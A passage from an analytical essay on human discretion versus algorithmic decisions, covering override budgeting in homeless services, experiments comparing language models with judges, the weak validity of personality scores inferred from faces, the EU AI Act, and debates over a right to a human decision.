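Even an agency that trusts its staff can't give every case full attention. Binns warns that access to individual justice can become unequal if some people get human judgement and others don't. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, ask how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, a default rule gives each available place to the neediest household, but the caseworker can override it when another household would benefit more. She knows how much more benefit each override would bring, but not what later cases will look like.

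Her best strategy is to override only if:

gain from overriding now ≥ value of keeping the override for later

Suppose a decision-maker has one override and two cases left. If she saves the override for the second case, she can expect the average gain from using it there, counting zero when the default is already right. In the invented example below, the default is right half the time in both offices and this average is 5, so she should override the first case only if doing so would gain at least 5.

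| | Gain when the default is wrong | Average gain over all cases | Chance of overriding the first case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office with similar cases | Always 10 | 5 | 50 per cent |
| Office with rare emergencies | 2 in nine cases out of ten, 82 in the tenth | 5 | 5 per cent |

In the first office she overrides whenever the default is wrong, but in the second she lets small improvements go and waits for an emergency. Multiplying every gain by 100 would change neither result, because the threshold would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions and for any number of cases and overrides. How often to use discretion depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their overall size.

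The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. No algorithm made recommendations then, so they trained a small decision tree to reproduce the usual placements and counted any placement that differed from the tree's as an override. A typical rise in the number of people who had recently left transitional housing was associated with 19 per cent lower odds that caseworkers would keep out a household the tree would have placed there. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, though this may be because people who wait out a weekend arrive in worse shape. The records don't show how much anyone benefited, so they can't establish that the overrides were good decisions.

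The model also leaves out Meehl's problem, because its caseworker knows exactly what each override would achieve. A real caseworker who sees too many exceptions would waste some of her overrides, though a limit on their number would restrict the damage. The limit would also be harsh on a family whose emergency came after she had used her last override. The model counts every increase in total welfare as an improvement. If a legislature deliberately put the neediest first, a caseworker who overrides that rule to help someone who would benefit more is replacing the legislature's aim with her own.

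### Can language models judge unusual cases?

Language models weaken the claim that a person is needed to notice unusual facts. The caregiving software couldn't take account of an amputation because its form had no field for one, but a language model can read the assessor's notes. It could also read a claimant's letter about how her employer pays her, and ask a follow-up question. It depends on what people tell it or put in the file, more than an official does. Spotting an unusual fact is easier than knowing how much weight to give it. A model that reads every letter could find too many exceptions, as clinicians do, so an agency would have to check its overrides in the same way.

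Experiments comparing models with judges suggest that models apply the law more strictly. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, and GPT-4o did the reverse. Prompting it to behave more like a human judge had little effect. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law should apply. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent for federal judges.

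These results weaken the case for always requiring a human to apply open-ended law. If judges respond to a defendant's likeable personality when the law makes it irrelevant, their discretion looks more like noise or bias than wisdom. But the researchers scored the answers against the law, so the experiments can't distinguish a judge who bent a rule for a good reason from one who misapplied it. Many decisions under open standards also have no agreed correct answer to score against.

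The claims about standards and aims also concern who has the authority to decide, and a model doesn't gain that authority by getting better at reading cases. If every child protection office used the same model to decide what counts as serious harm, the model's interpretation would become the national rule even though no court or legislature had adopted it.

### Recognising such a decision

*AI cannot predict the future* recommends Wang and colleagues' 27 questions about predictive systems to campaigners and developers. To find out whether a decision needs individual judgement, an institution can start by asking whether a perfect prediction would settle it. A college that knew every applicant's future grades would still have to decide what kind of student body it wanted.

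Successful appeals can also help show which decisions need individual judgement. If officials keep reversing decisions because of the same missing fact, the form needs a field for it. If the decisive fact is different each time and other staff can confirm it, the agency needs someone who can hear it before the decision takes effect.

An institution can test whether a decision needs judgement by giving the same files to several officials separately and then letting them compare their reasons. If they agree once one of them points out a fact the others missed, better files may be enough. If they still disagree and each can defend a reading of the standard or a choice of aims, the decision needs judgement, and someone with authority should settle any questions the cases share. If they can't explain their differences, or the same official decides the same file differently a month later, more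 discretion would only add noise.

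## Should a decision rest on personality inferred from a face?

Some employers use software that scores applicants on traits such as conscientiousness, and some of that software works from the applicant's face. Such a score may depend on the applicant's glasses or camera, so it can mislead even a recruiter who weighs it carefully against the rest of the application. Before asking who should use the score, one has to ask about its construct validity, which is how well it measures the intended trait.

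### From a photograph to a score

The traits are usually the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (organisation, responsibility), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (compassion, trust) and neuroticism (anxiety, emotional volatility). Psychologists normally measure them with questionnaires. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, trained a system to predict the questionnaire results from photographs.

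The researchers advertised on social networks for Russian-speaking volunteers, who answered 75 questions about themselves and uploaded several photographs of their faces. The researchers asked for good lighting, a neutral expression and no makeup. After discarding careless answers and unsuitable pictures, they had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people.

The system consists of two neural networks. The researchers trained the first on about two million photographs from the internet to turn a face into 128 numbers that stay similar across pictures of the same person but differ between people. The second turns those numbers into five trait scores. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the volunteers, with separate versions for men and women, adjusting it until its scores came as close as possible to the questionnaire results. The system can then score a new face without the person answering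 any questions.

Kachur and colleagues tested the system on the remaining 1,245 volunteers. The correlation between photo scores and questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness. The average was 0.243. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here about 6 per cent. If both scores follow a bell curve, the correlation *r* also gives the chance of ranking two random people correctly:

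chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For the average trait this is 58 per cent, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The table applies the same arithmetic to an employer who rejects the lowest-scoring half of 1,000 applicants. The last row uses the highest correlation that Kachur and colleagues cite between people's own answers and ratings by close relatives or colleagues.

| Source of the score | Correlation | Shared variance | Right order | Rejected, though in the top half on the questionnaire |
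| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 per cent | 50 per cent | 250 |
| Photo, women's openness | 0.14 | 2 per cent | 54 per cent | about 230 |
| Photo, average trait | 0.24 | 6 per cent | 58 per cent | about 210 |
| Photo, men's conscientiousness | 0.36 | 13 per cent | 62 per cent | about 190 |
| Relative or colleague, at best | 0.49 | 24 per cent | 66 per cent | about 170 |

An employer who used an average photo score would therefore wrongly reject about 210 people, about 40 fewer than one who tossed a coin.

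Individual scores are less accurate than the rankings suggest. The photo scores missed the questionnaire scores by 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations on average, whereas assuming that everyone is average would give an error of about 0.8. The photo scores did worse because the researchers compared scores that were as spread out as the questionnaire scores, although such a weak relation justifies only small departures from the average. A developer could reduce the error by moving every score towards the average, but the ranking would stay the same and nearly everyone would have a score close to average.

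### Ninety-six thousand MBA graduates

If face scores capture personality, they should predict things that personality affects, such as careers. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, applied a later version of the system to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 people with US business degrees. The resulting scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predicted school rank, pay, job changes and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did.

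Guenzel and colleagues give the details in a March 2025 draft, though some figures may have changed since. For each outcome, they weighted the five scores to fit it, then compared the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" combination to the fifth with the least desirable.

| Difference between top and bottom fifth | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank of business school | 7.3 per cent | 17.3 per cent |
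| First pay, adjusted only for graduation year | 8.4 per cent | 11.8 per cent |
| First pay, fully adjusted | 4.3 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| First pay, also adjusted for occupation | 2.8 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Pay growth over five years | 2.2 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Time at first employer | 20 per cent | 37 per cent |

The full adjustment accounts for race, age, business school and a computer's rating of attractiveness. It also accounts for features of the photograph, including blur, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and the likelihood of digital editing. For comparison, the gap in starting pay between Black and white graduates, adjusted in the same way, was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women.

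These differences are interesting in a large population but help little in choosing between two applicants. The middle half of the men earned between about 89,000 and 179,000 dollars in their first job. With that much variation, a man from the top fifth would earn more than a man from the bottom fifth roughly 54 times in 100, even using the larger gap of 8.4 per cent.

The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the data, calculated them from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study can therefore show that some faces are more common in better-paid jobs, but it can't show whether people with better photo scores earn more than colleagues at the same firm with the same job and experience.

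### What else could predict pay

A score inferred from a face can predict pay without measuring personality. Graduates from rich families may have better dentists, better haircuts and professional portraits, and their families may also know more employers. Adjusting for blur and glasses removes only part of this effect of family wealth. The adjustment for attractiveness uses another algorithm's rating, so any aspect of attractiveness missing from that rating can still affect the result.

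Other people's reactions are harder to rule out. Suppose employers prefer faces that look dependable, although the people who have them are no more dependable than anyone else. Those people will get better jobs, and a photo score that is higher for such faces will predict their pay. An employer who used the score would then be copying other employers' prejudice. Guenzel and colleagues later found that people earn more when their traits suit their occupation, but this doesn't settle the question, because someone who looks like a salesman may also find it easier to get and keep a good sales job.

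Kachur and colleagues suggest that faces and personality could be linked because genes and hormones influence both, because habitual expressions may leave lasting marks, or because people may grow into the character that others see in their faces. All of these are possible, but a network that predicts questionnaire answers doesn't show which, if any, is correct. The researchers concede that they can't separate the face from the choices people make when photographing themselves. Conscientious volunteers might, for instance, have followed the lighting instructions more closely, which could be one reason conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict.

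*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises Kachur and colleagues for treating the network's accuracy as evidence that facial structure carries information about personality. It adds that, contrary to their claim, the network still relied on human judgement because it learned from people's ratings of themselves.

The photo scores also correlate with each other differently than the questionnaire scores do. On the questionnaire, more agreeable volunteers tended to be slightly more open, with a correlation of 0.20 for men and 0.23 for women. In the photo scores, volunteers rated more agreeable tended to be rated less open, with a correlation of −0.32 for men and −0.24 for women. At least one of these two photo scores must therefore reflect much besides the trait it is named after.

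Some evidence suggests that personality scores inferred from photos do reflect personality. Guenzel and colleagues found that people whose photos scored higher on conscientiousness tended to have attended higher-ranked schools, while those whose photos scored higher on extraversion tended to have attended lower-ranked schools but earned more. Studies using questionnaires had found similar patterns for academic results and job performance. If the extraversion score measured only good looks, it would be unlikely to predict both a lower-ranked school and higher pay. But some results differed between men and women. Higher agreeableness scores predicted a better school for men and a worse one for women, and higher conscientiousness scores predicted faster pay growth for men and slower growth for women.

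The most direct test compares photo scores with questionnaire answers. The MBA graduates in the LinkedIn sample took no personality assessments, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, a summary from the business school where two of the researchers work. But for a separate group of 924 people from leading MBA programmes, slides by Guenzel and colleagues from February 2025 report average correlations between photo scores and survey answers of 0.166 for men and 0.186 for women. The two sets of scores thus shared only about 3 per cent of their variance, so whatever predicts pay could easily lie in the 97 per cent they did not share.

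Researchers could test this by comparing graduates who gave the same survey answers. If the photo score still predicted their pay, it would reflect something the survey missed. That might be class or other people's reactions, but it might also be real personality, since people don't describe themselves perfectly. Ratings by the graduates' colleagues would help tell these apart.

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* likens the study to the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because photo scores are weakly related to the questionnaire answers of people the network wasn't trained on. But it would accurately describe an employer who treated that weak relation as knowledge about one applicant.

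### Glasses, headscarves and file formats

Companies that sell personality scores usually keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders have tested the products by changing things that shouldn't matter. Reporters at Bavaria's public broadcaster tested Retorio, a start-up whose software derives Big Five scores from video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, they filmed an actress in different outfits. Her conscientiousness score fell when she wore glasses, and her neuroticism score fell sharply when she wore a headscarf. A bookshelf in the background also improved the results.

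Retorio replied by comparing its assessment to a normal job interview. Interviewers probably do react to glasses and bookshelves, but a company that sells a measurement of personality needs to do better, because the actress had the same personality in every video. A test with one actress is enough to show that the score depends on something other than personality, but it can't show how often this changes a hiring decision.

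Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, more systematically in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022). Both products infer personality from text instead of faces. Using the profiles of real job applicants, the researchers found that both gave substantially different results for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, although the vendors treat the two as interchangeable. Crystal's scores often changed with the file format of the same résumé. Crystal claims that 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use its products, but that figure doesn't separate hiring from other uses such as sales.

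HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces. It had claimed to measure qualities including "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". In November 2019, the privacy organisation EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the company judged applicants' appearance with a secret algorithm (EPIC, *In re HireVue*). SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that HireVue removed the facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this the following January. HireVue explained that its analysis of applicants' language had improved so much that the visual part no longer added significant value. EPIC (2021) quotes the company as saying that the technology "wasn't worth the concern".

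HireVue didn't concede in its explanation that the facial scores were invalid, and it had other reasons to drop them because it was facing a complaint. But the explanation gives any employer considering such a tool reason to ask how much facial analysis adds to what applicants have already said and written.

### What a usable score would need

To establish construct validity, a vendor would have to compare its scores with independent evidence of the trait, such as colleagues' ratings, for people like those who apply for the job. Kachur and colleagues studied mostly white, Russian-speaking volunteers and warn that other populations need separate tests. The vendor would also have to show that the scores don't track income, photo quality or ethnicity more closely than they track the trait.

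A score should stay the same when only irrelevant things change. The Photo Big 5 may do better on this than Retorio did. Guenzel and colleagues state in their slides that clothes, makeup, haircut and facial expression have little or no effect on its scores. They also compared 273 people's LinkedIn photographs with MBA directory pictures taken, on average, about eight years earlier. People with higher scores in one picture usually had higher scores in the other. This makes the scores more trustworthy as measurements of a face, but a stable score can still measure something other than personality.

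The person also needs an explanation that she can contest. An applicant rejected for a missing qualification can produce the certificate. If an employer rejects her because an algorithm inferred low conscientiousness from her photo, the explanation ends in 128 unnamed numbers, and she cannot show that any of them is wrong. She could offer references from former managers as evidence that she is reliable, but an employer who would accept them as a rebuttal could have asked for them in the first place and left out the photo.

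Even if a score is accurate, it might be unfair to judge a person on what it measures. Guenzel and colleagues write that they are not advocating the use of such scores to screen applicants. They note that an employer could program the software to select equal shares of each race and sex, and ask whether it would then be ethical to reject some white men because their faces predict less desirable personalities. They think rejecting people on this basis fails to respect them as individuals. It would also weaken the incentive to change, because someone who has worked hard to become more reliable may still have the same face.

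An applicant has little control over her face, so it is a poor thing to hold against her. The same lack of control makes face scores hard to fake, which is the best argument for using them. Applicants can falsely claim to be hard-working on a questionnaire, and Guenzel and colleagues note that detailed instructions for beating one widely used behavioural test are easy to find online. They also cite research attributing 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in Big Five traits to genes, so an employer who uses a questionnaire also judges people partly on what they were born with. But an applicant who fills in a questionnaire at least reports how she behaves, and the employer can check her answers against her record.

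### Could a recruiter correct the score?

Human review wouldn't make an invalid score valid. A recruiter who sees an applicant's low conscientiousness score can check whether the software analysed the right photograph, but she can't check the inference. If she looks at the face herself, she is using the same weak evidence. If she consults the applicant's work history, she may reach a good decision, but the score will only have given her a suspicion to overcome. Like the nurse checking the health-cost algorithm's selections, she also can't help anyone the software has already passed over.

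People who judge faces unaided may do no better. Kachur and colleagues cite correlations of −0.01 to 0.29 between people's self-reported traits and the ratings of strangers who have just met them, and argue that their network outperforms the average stranger, but this depends on the trait. In one study they list, six people rated each of 123 standardised photographs. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with extraversion, higher than the network's 0.19 for men and 0.27 for women. For conscientiousness, their correlation was −0.03, compared with 0.34 to 0.36 for the network. The accuracy of both methods is also mostly untested on the pictures that employers are likely to find. *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces* notes that only a couple of studies have tested the validity of first impressions from ordinary, unstandardised photographs.

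Employers can assess applicants without inferring personality from a face. They can ask for a sample of work or speak to people who have worked with the applicant, and colleagues' ratings agree with self-reports better than strangers' ratings do. A Retorio customer quoted by Downes.ca defends the software by asking whether people are better or worse judges of character. This is the right kind of question, and the software might sometimes be the better choice if the only alternative were a recruiter glancing at the same photograph. Since a recruiter who has seen a photograph may be unable to ignore it, an employer who stops using face scores also has good reason to withhold photographs from the first round of selection.

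### What the EU bans

The EU AI Act bans some inferences from faces. Article 5 prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also prohibits inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the workplace ban also covers job applicants.

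The ban on inferring emotions has a scientific basis. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on whether facial movements reveal what someone feels. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can accompany different emotions. A person may also scowl because she is concentrating. The Act's preamble likewise cites limited reliability and variation between cultures and situations as reasons for the ban.

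Article 5's list of banned biometric inferences does not include personality, and a lasting trait such as conscientiousness is not an emotion in the ordinary sense. Two other parts of Article 5 mention personality. One prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or assessing their personality traits. The other prohibits social scoring, which includes rating people over time on inferred personality characteristics, if the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated context. A single score from an applicant's photograph would not obviously fall under either, so it seems to fall outside the outright bans, though hiring software is subject to the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems.

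Some products will be harder to classify. Video-interview software that detects signs of fear or embarrassment and uses them to calculate neuroticism is inferring emotions, so the vendor can't avoid the ban by reporting only the neuroticism score. A network that infers neuroticism directly from a still photograph may avoid it, although the scientific case for that inference is no stronger. Article 5 would then let an employer use software to infer from an applicant's photograph that she is an anxious person, even though the Act would stop him from using it to infer that she is anxious during her interview.

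## Is a person owed a human decision even when the machine is more accurate?

If an employer rejects an applicant because of a face score, she can object that the score doesn't measure her character. More accurate software is harder to object to. Suppose a housing agency has a program that is wrong about 4 per cent of applications, while its staff are wrong about 8 per cent, and that the program leaves no group worse off. An applicant refused by the program can't complain that a person would have been more likely to get her case right. If the agency still owes her a human decision, the reason must lie in how it treats her, and it must be a strong one, because staff would make 400 more mistakes in every 10,000 applications.

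In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high, and so does choosing the less accurate decision-maker.

### Being heard, reasons and trading places

Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, argues that a right to a human decision is becoming a human right. He collects lawmakers' moral arguments for it. Some lawmakers object that automated decisions lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows". Others object that the person affected cannot take part in the decision or that no one is accountable for it.

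Older writing on fair procedure, much of which Huq discusses, explains these claims more fully. Jerry Mashaw held that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that denying them the chance damages their self-worth. T.R.S. Allan argued that citizens owe the law allegiance only if they can take part as morally responsible equals, so a hearing matters even when it doesn't change the result. Frederick Schauer defended general rules against the demand for individual treatment, but still saw giving reasons as a way to show respect and open a conversation.

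The argument from accountability is that a person should have to answer for the decision. A rejected applicant can ask the official for a reason, and the official may have to defend that reason to a superior or a court. A program can print an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose if the explanation is bad.

A fourth argument is that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) makes this argument mainly about the criminal jury. It argues that a juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be the defendant, and that knowing this makes the verdict an act of self-rule instead of something imposed from outside. A machine cannot be a defendant, so on this view it should not be a juror.

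In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that some decisions should stay with people even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense. One could object that the possibility of judges and defendants trading places matters only because it makes judges careful and keeps punishments within what they would accept for themselves. If a machine achieved both, a human judge would have no further advantage. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez answer that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that no one can automate mercy even in principle. A court could program a machine to give shorter sentences to dying defendants, for example, but that would just be a more lenient rule.

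The argument fits juries better than agencies. A well-paid housing official is unlikely ever to need the agency's help, so he could trade places with the applicant only in theory.

### Huq's case against the right

Huq finds that none of the grounds he examines justifies a right to a human decision. He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and have enough past data on, such as those about welfare, bail and sentencing. Because people choose a model's design and training data, every automated decision already has some human input. The right therefore adds something only if it requires a person to act after the algorithm has classified the individual, and its defenders have to explain why human judgement matters at that point.

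In Huq's view, neither accuracy nor transparency explains why a person would be owed a human decision. Machines usually make fewer errors at tasks that either could do. Officials often can't say how they reached a conclusion, and no one can look inside their heads to check.

Huq then asks whether taking part has value in itself. US defendants may represent themselves or choose a lawyer, and most choose a lawyer. From this he infers that the law protects the choice of a representative and not personal involvement. This inference seems too quick, because a defendant whose lawyer speaks for her is still taking part.

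Huq's argument about dignity is better. A hearing before an official can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger discusses the applicant's failings, perhaps in public, and may dislike her. She might prefer a machine that doesn't judge her character. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker will fade as people get used to machines. He points out that mercy is discretionary, so no one has a right to it. But a defendant might still have a claim to a judge who is able to show mercy.

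Huq concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to Allan. He says only that he isn't persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person individually in its decisions. The two sides disagree here about what makes a state legitimate, and evidence about error rates can't settle that disagreement.

### Catherine Taylor's appeal

A hearing can also correct mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Even a program that is more accurate overall will make some mistakes like this, and the person affected may be the only one who knows.

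Huq replies that people with bad cases will appeal too, and he expects wealth, education and class to affect who appeals. Suppose the housing program refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and 100 people appeal, including 20 of the 50. If an official decides 80 per cent of both the good and the bad appeals correctly, she reverses 16 wrongful refusals and wrongly accepts 16 other applicants. The agency still has 50 mistakes, made up of 34 wrongful refusals and 16 wrongful acceptances.

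The appeals are worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone a home does more harm than wrongly granting one. But if the agency has a fixed number of homes, each wrongful grant takes one from somebody else. The result also depends on what the official has to decide. An error in a record, like the one in Taylor's case, is relatively easy to prove with documents. If the official were right in 95 per cent of such appeals, she would correct 19 wrongful refusals and wrongly accept only 4 people. A right to have factual errors corrected is therefore easier to defend than a right to have a person reassess the same facts.

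Huq adds that new information is irrelevant when the law lists the facts that count, as a speed limit does. This is true of facts that aren't on the list, but a driver can still argue that the camera photographed a different car.

His main example of harmful discretion is US federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court let judges depart from guidelines that had worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The example is a reason not to assume that discretion helps, but it is weak evidence about appeals. Judges gained discretion over every sentence, and errors are hard to count because there is no agreed correct sentence.

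If errors come from poor data, Huq would rather improve the data than correct cases one at a time. Better data would help future applicants, but Taylor would still need housing.

### Reasons, evidence and power

Huq also doubts that the state owes everyone reasons. Police stop people in the street without giving any, and the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation. But these examples could equally show that the state often fails to give reasons it owes. Huq adds that algorithms have reasons behind them, because designers chose the target and the data for a purpose. Those reasons might explain why an agency counts unpaid rent against applicants, but an applicant could not learn from them that the agency has recorded a missed payment under her name, which she needs to know to dispute the record.

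He takes more seriously the objection that algorithms punish people on statistical evidence. Suppose one man sees that a laptop's screen is blue, while another, in a different room, believes it is blue because it is blue 90% of the time. If the screen had been red, only the first man would have believed something different. Similarly, if an agency found someone guilty of fraud because most people like her commit fraud, it would find her guilty whether or not she had cheated, so the threat of punishment would give her no reason to be honest.

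Huq responds, correctly, that a machine can use evidence about the individual. Huq also argues that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's, but the defendant has her own interest in being able to avoid punishment by obeying the law. That interest entitles her to be judged on evidence about what she did, whether a person or a machine assesses it.

Finally, Huq considers effects on society. Requiring a human decision-maker can slow the use of dangerous powers, such as lethal drones, and leave room for the law to develop. He sympathizes with worries that algorithms will give more power to governments and large companies. But an individual right works only if scattered people choose to use it, and he thinks audits or changes to institutions would often do more.

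His conclusion does not extend to decisions with a moral component, including many made at trials, because he thinks current machines are unsuited to them. He could therefore agree with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that a machine should not decide guilt today. They would disagree if machines became good at moral judgement, because only Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still object.

### A right to a better machine

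Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human one. The algorithm must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well-calibrated", which is that predicted probabilities match how often things happen. Huq describes the idea as tentative and leaves most of the details for later work. An industry standard would give little protection in an industry where most products are poor.

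In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq's approach. He treats human judgement as another kind of algorithm, with faults of its own, and asks which kind does better. An agency can't make that comparison if it tests its software for bias and error but assumes its staff are sound. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, especially where they now wait years for a hearing. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. This may be partly because people who trade more often also have more disputes. eBay also differs from public housing, because its customers can take their business elsewhere.

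Even a well-calibrated system will wrongly refuse some people. Huq argues that the important question is whether the system was flawed, not whether it made an error in Taylor's case. He compares this with criminal trials, where the reasonable doubt standard means accepting that courts will convict some innocent people. But accepting in advance that some unknown people will suffer errors is different from refusing to correct an error after someone has pointed it out. Taylor could accept that the agency had bought the best program available and still reasonably expect the agency to fix her record.

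### What people say they want

People often prefer human decision-makers in surveys and experiments, but their reasons vary. Huq cites a 2018 Accenture survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. That preference may reflect a dislike of video calls as much as a dislike of algorithms.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most earlier experiments, people rated human decision-makers as fairer than fully automated ones. Far fewer experiments compared full automation with a combination of person and machine, and their results were mixed. Two found no significant difference in perceived fairness. A third found that the combination improved perceptions for simple tasks, but improved them for complex tasks only when participants saw the options side by side.

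Yurrita and colleagues based a study on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing 21 people who rent out their homes, they gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city used either software alone or software together with a person. They also varied the type of model and whether its data were public, but neither had a clear effect on its own. Participants rated the combination of software and a person as more able and more benevolent than software alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw it as having more integrity. Participants who rated the decision-maker higher on ability and integrity also tended to rate the process as fairer.

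A city can use these ratings to estimate how people will receive its system, but they don't measure whether adding a person made the decisions better. The participants also read a scenario, and someone facing a real fine might care more about the result.

Participants in this study seem to prefer humans partly because they believe humans make the process more competent. If the machine alone is more accurate, as this section assumes, that part of their preference is based on a mistake. Yurrita and colleagues also cite a suggestion that people prefer humans because they expect them to be easier to persuade. That could reflect a wish to be heard or a hope for special treatment.

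Following public preferences can lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had an effective model for finding defective water pipes but dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The human method that replaced it found far fewer of them. The residents' distrust was a good reason to explain the model or let them check its results, but it didn't make the human method better at finding bad pipes.

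People's preferences justify offering them a choice when doing so places little burden on others. They can also affect compliance, since some research has found that people obey the law more readily when officials have listened to them, though other researchers dispute this. But preferences alone can't establish what a person is owed, because a right to reasons, if she has one, doesn't depend on whether most people care about reasons.

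### Protecting agency instead

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, agrees that the general right is a mistake but proposes a different replacement. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he argues that one rule can't suit fields as different as consumer finance and health care, and that human intervention sometimes makes things worse. He cites what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the "MABA-MABA trap" in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the mistake of adding a person to fix an algorithm's weaknesses as if the two would simply combine their strengths. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he goes further, concluding that the right has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should protect human agency instead.

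He would do this by involving people at other stages. Those affected could help shape a system before anyone uses it, challenge individual decisions afterwards, and rely on regular reviews of its overall effects. Some decisions, such as dismissing an employee, could still be reserved for people. Unlike Huq, he keeps individual challenges. Catherine Taylor could then correct her record, but an agency would also have to deal with people like Elizabeth Taylor.

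People may have little agency even when they formally have a choice. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) distinguishes opting for a future from merely selecting one of the options on offer. An AI system can influence which futures seem realistic before anyone chooses, and someone who then accepts a recommendation, or fails to appeal, will seem to have chosen freely. Ji adds that researchers studying human oversight usually examine whether the professional using the system exercises good judgement, and focus less on whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

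Suppose an employment office's software shows a woman three training courses. The software leaves out nursing because few people with similar records have finished that course. She picks bookkeeping and an adviser approves it. She has had a choice and a human decision, but neither gave her a chance to say that she has spent six years caring for her father and wants to be a nurse. Opting out of the software would help only if the adviser asked what she wanted to do. Ji writes mainly about careers and other life-changing choices, so the argument is weaker for a minor decision such as a parking fine.

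### When the human is rushed, silent and unaccountable

Most of these arguments depend on an official who listens and explains. In the city with 62 bail judges, hearings were usually too short for that. If nobody asks a defendant anything, the defendant has not been heard in Mashaw's or Allan's sense. If the judge gives no reasons and no one reviews her decision, the arguments from reasons and accountability don't support having her decide either.

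Those arguments still support requirements for how the decision is made. The housing agency could let its software decide first, tell each refused applicant which facts counted against her, and name an official who must answer if she disputes them. This would give her more of what Schauer and Mashaw valued than a silent interview would. But it might not satisfy Allan if treating someone as an equal citizen requires another citizen to listen before the state acts.

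The role-reversal argument is stronger, because even a silent judge could one day be a defendant. But that is little comfort to someone whose judge has not looked up from the file, and a judge who knows nothing about a defendant is unlikely to see a reason for mercy. The argument is most convincing when the state condemns someone for what she has done and the people judging her take their time, as jurors usually do. It is a much weaker reason to have a human decide who gets a flat.

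Automation could also free staff time for better hearings. Staff who spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 housing applications spend 100,000 minutes in total. If software made the first decisions and the agency kept the same staff, they could spend more than three hours with each of 500 refused applicants who asked to see someone.

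## What does efficiency cost in accountability?

An agency that automates its first decisions can use the staff time it saves for longer hearings, or it can cut staff. Cutting staff is cheaper, but it leaves fewer people who can explain or correct a decision. The loss of accountability depends on which human work the agency removes.

### What automation saves

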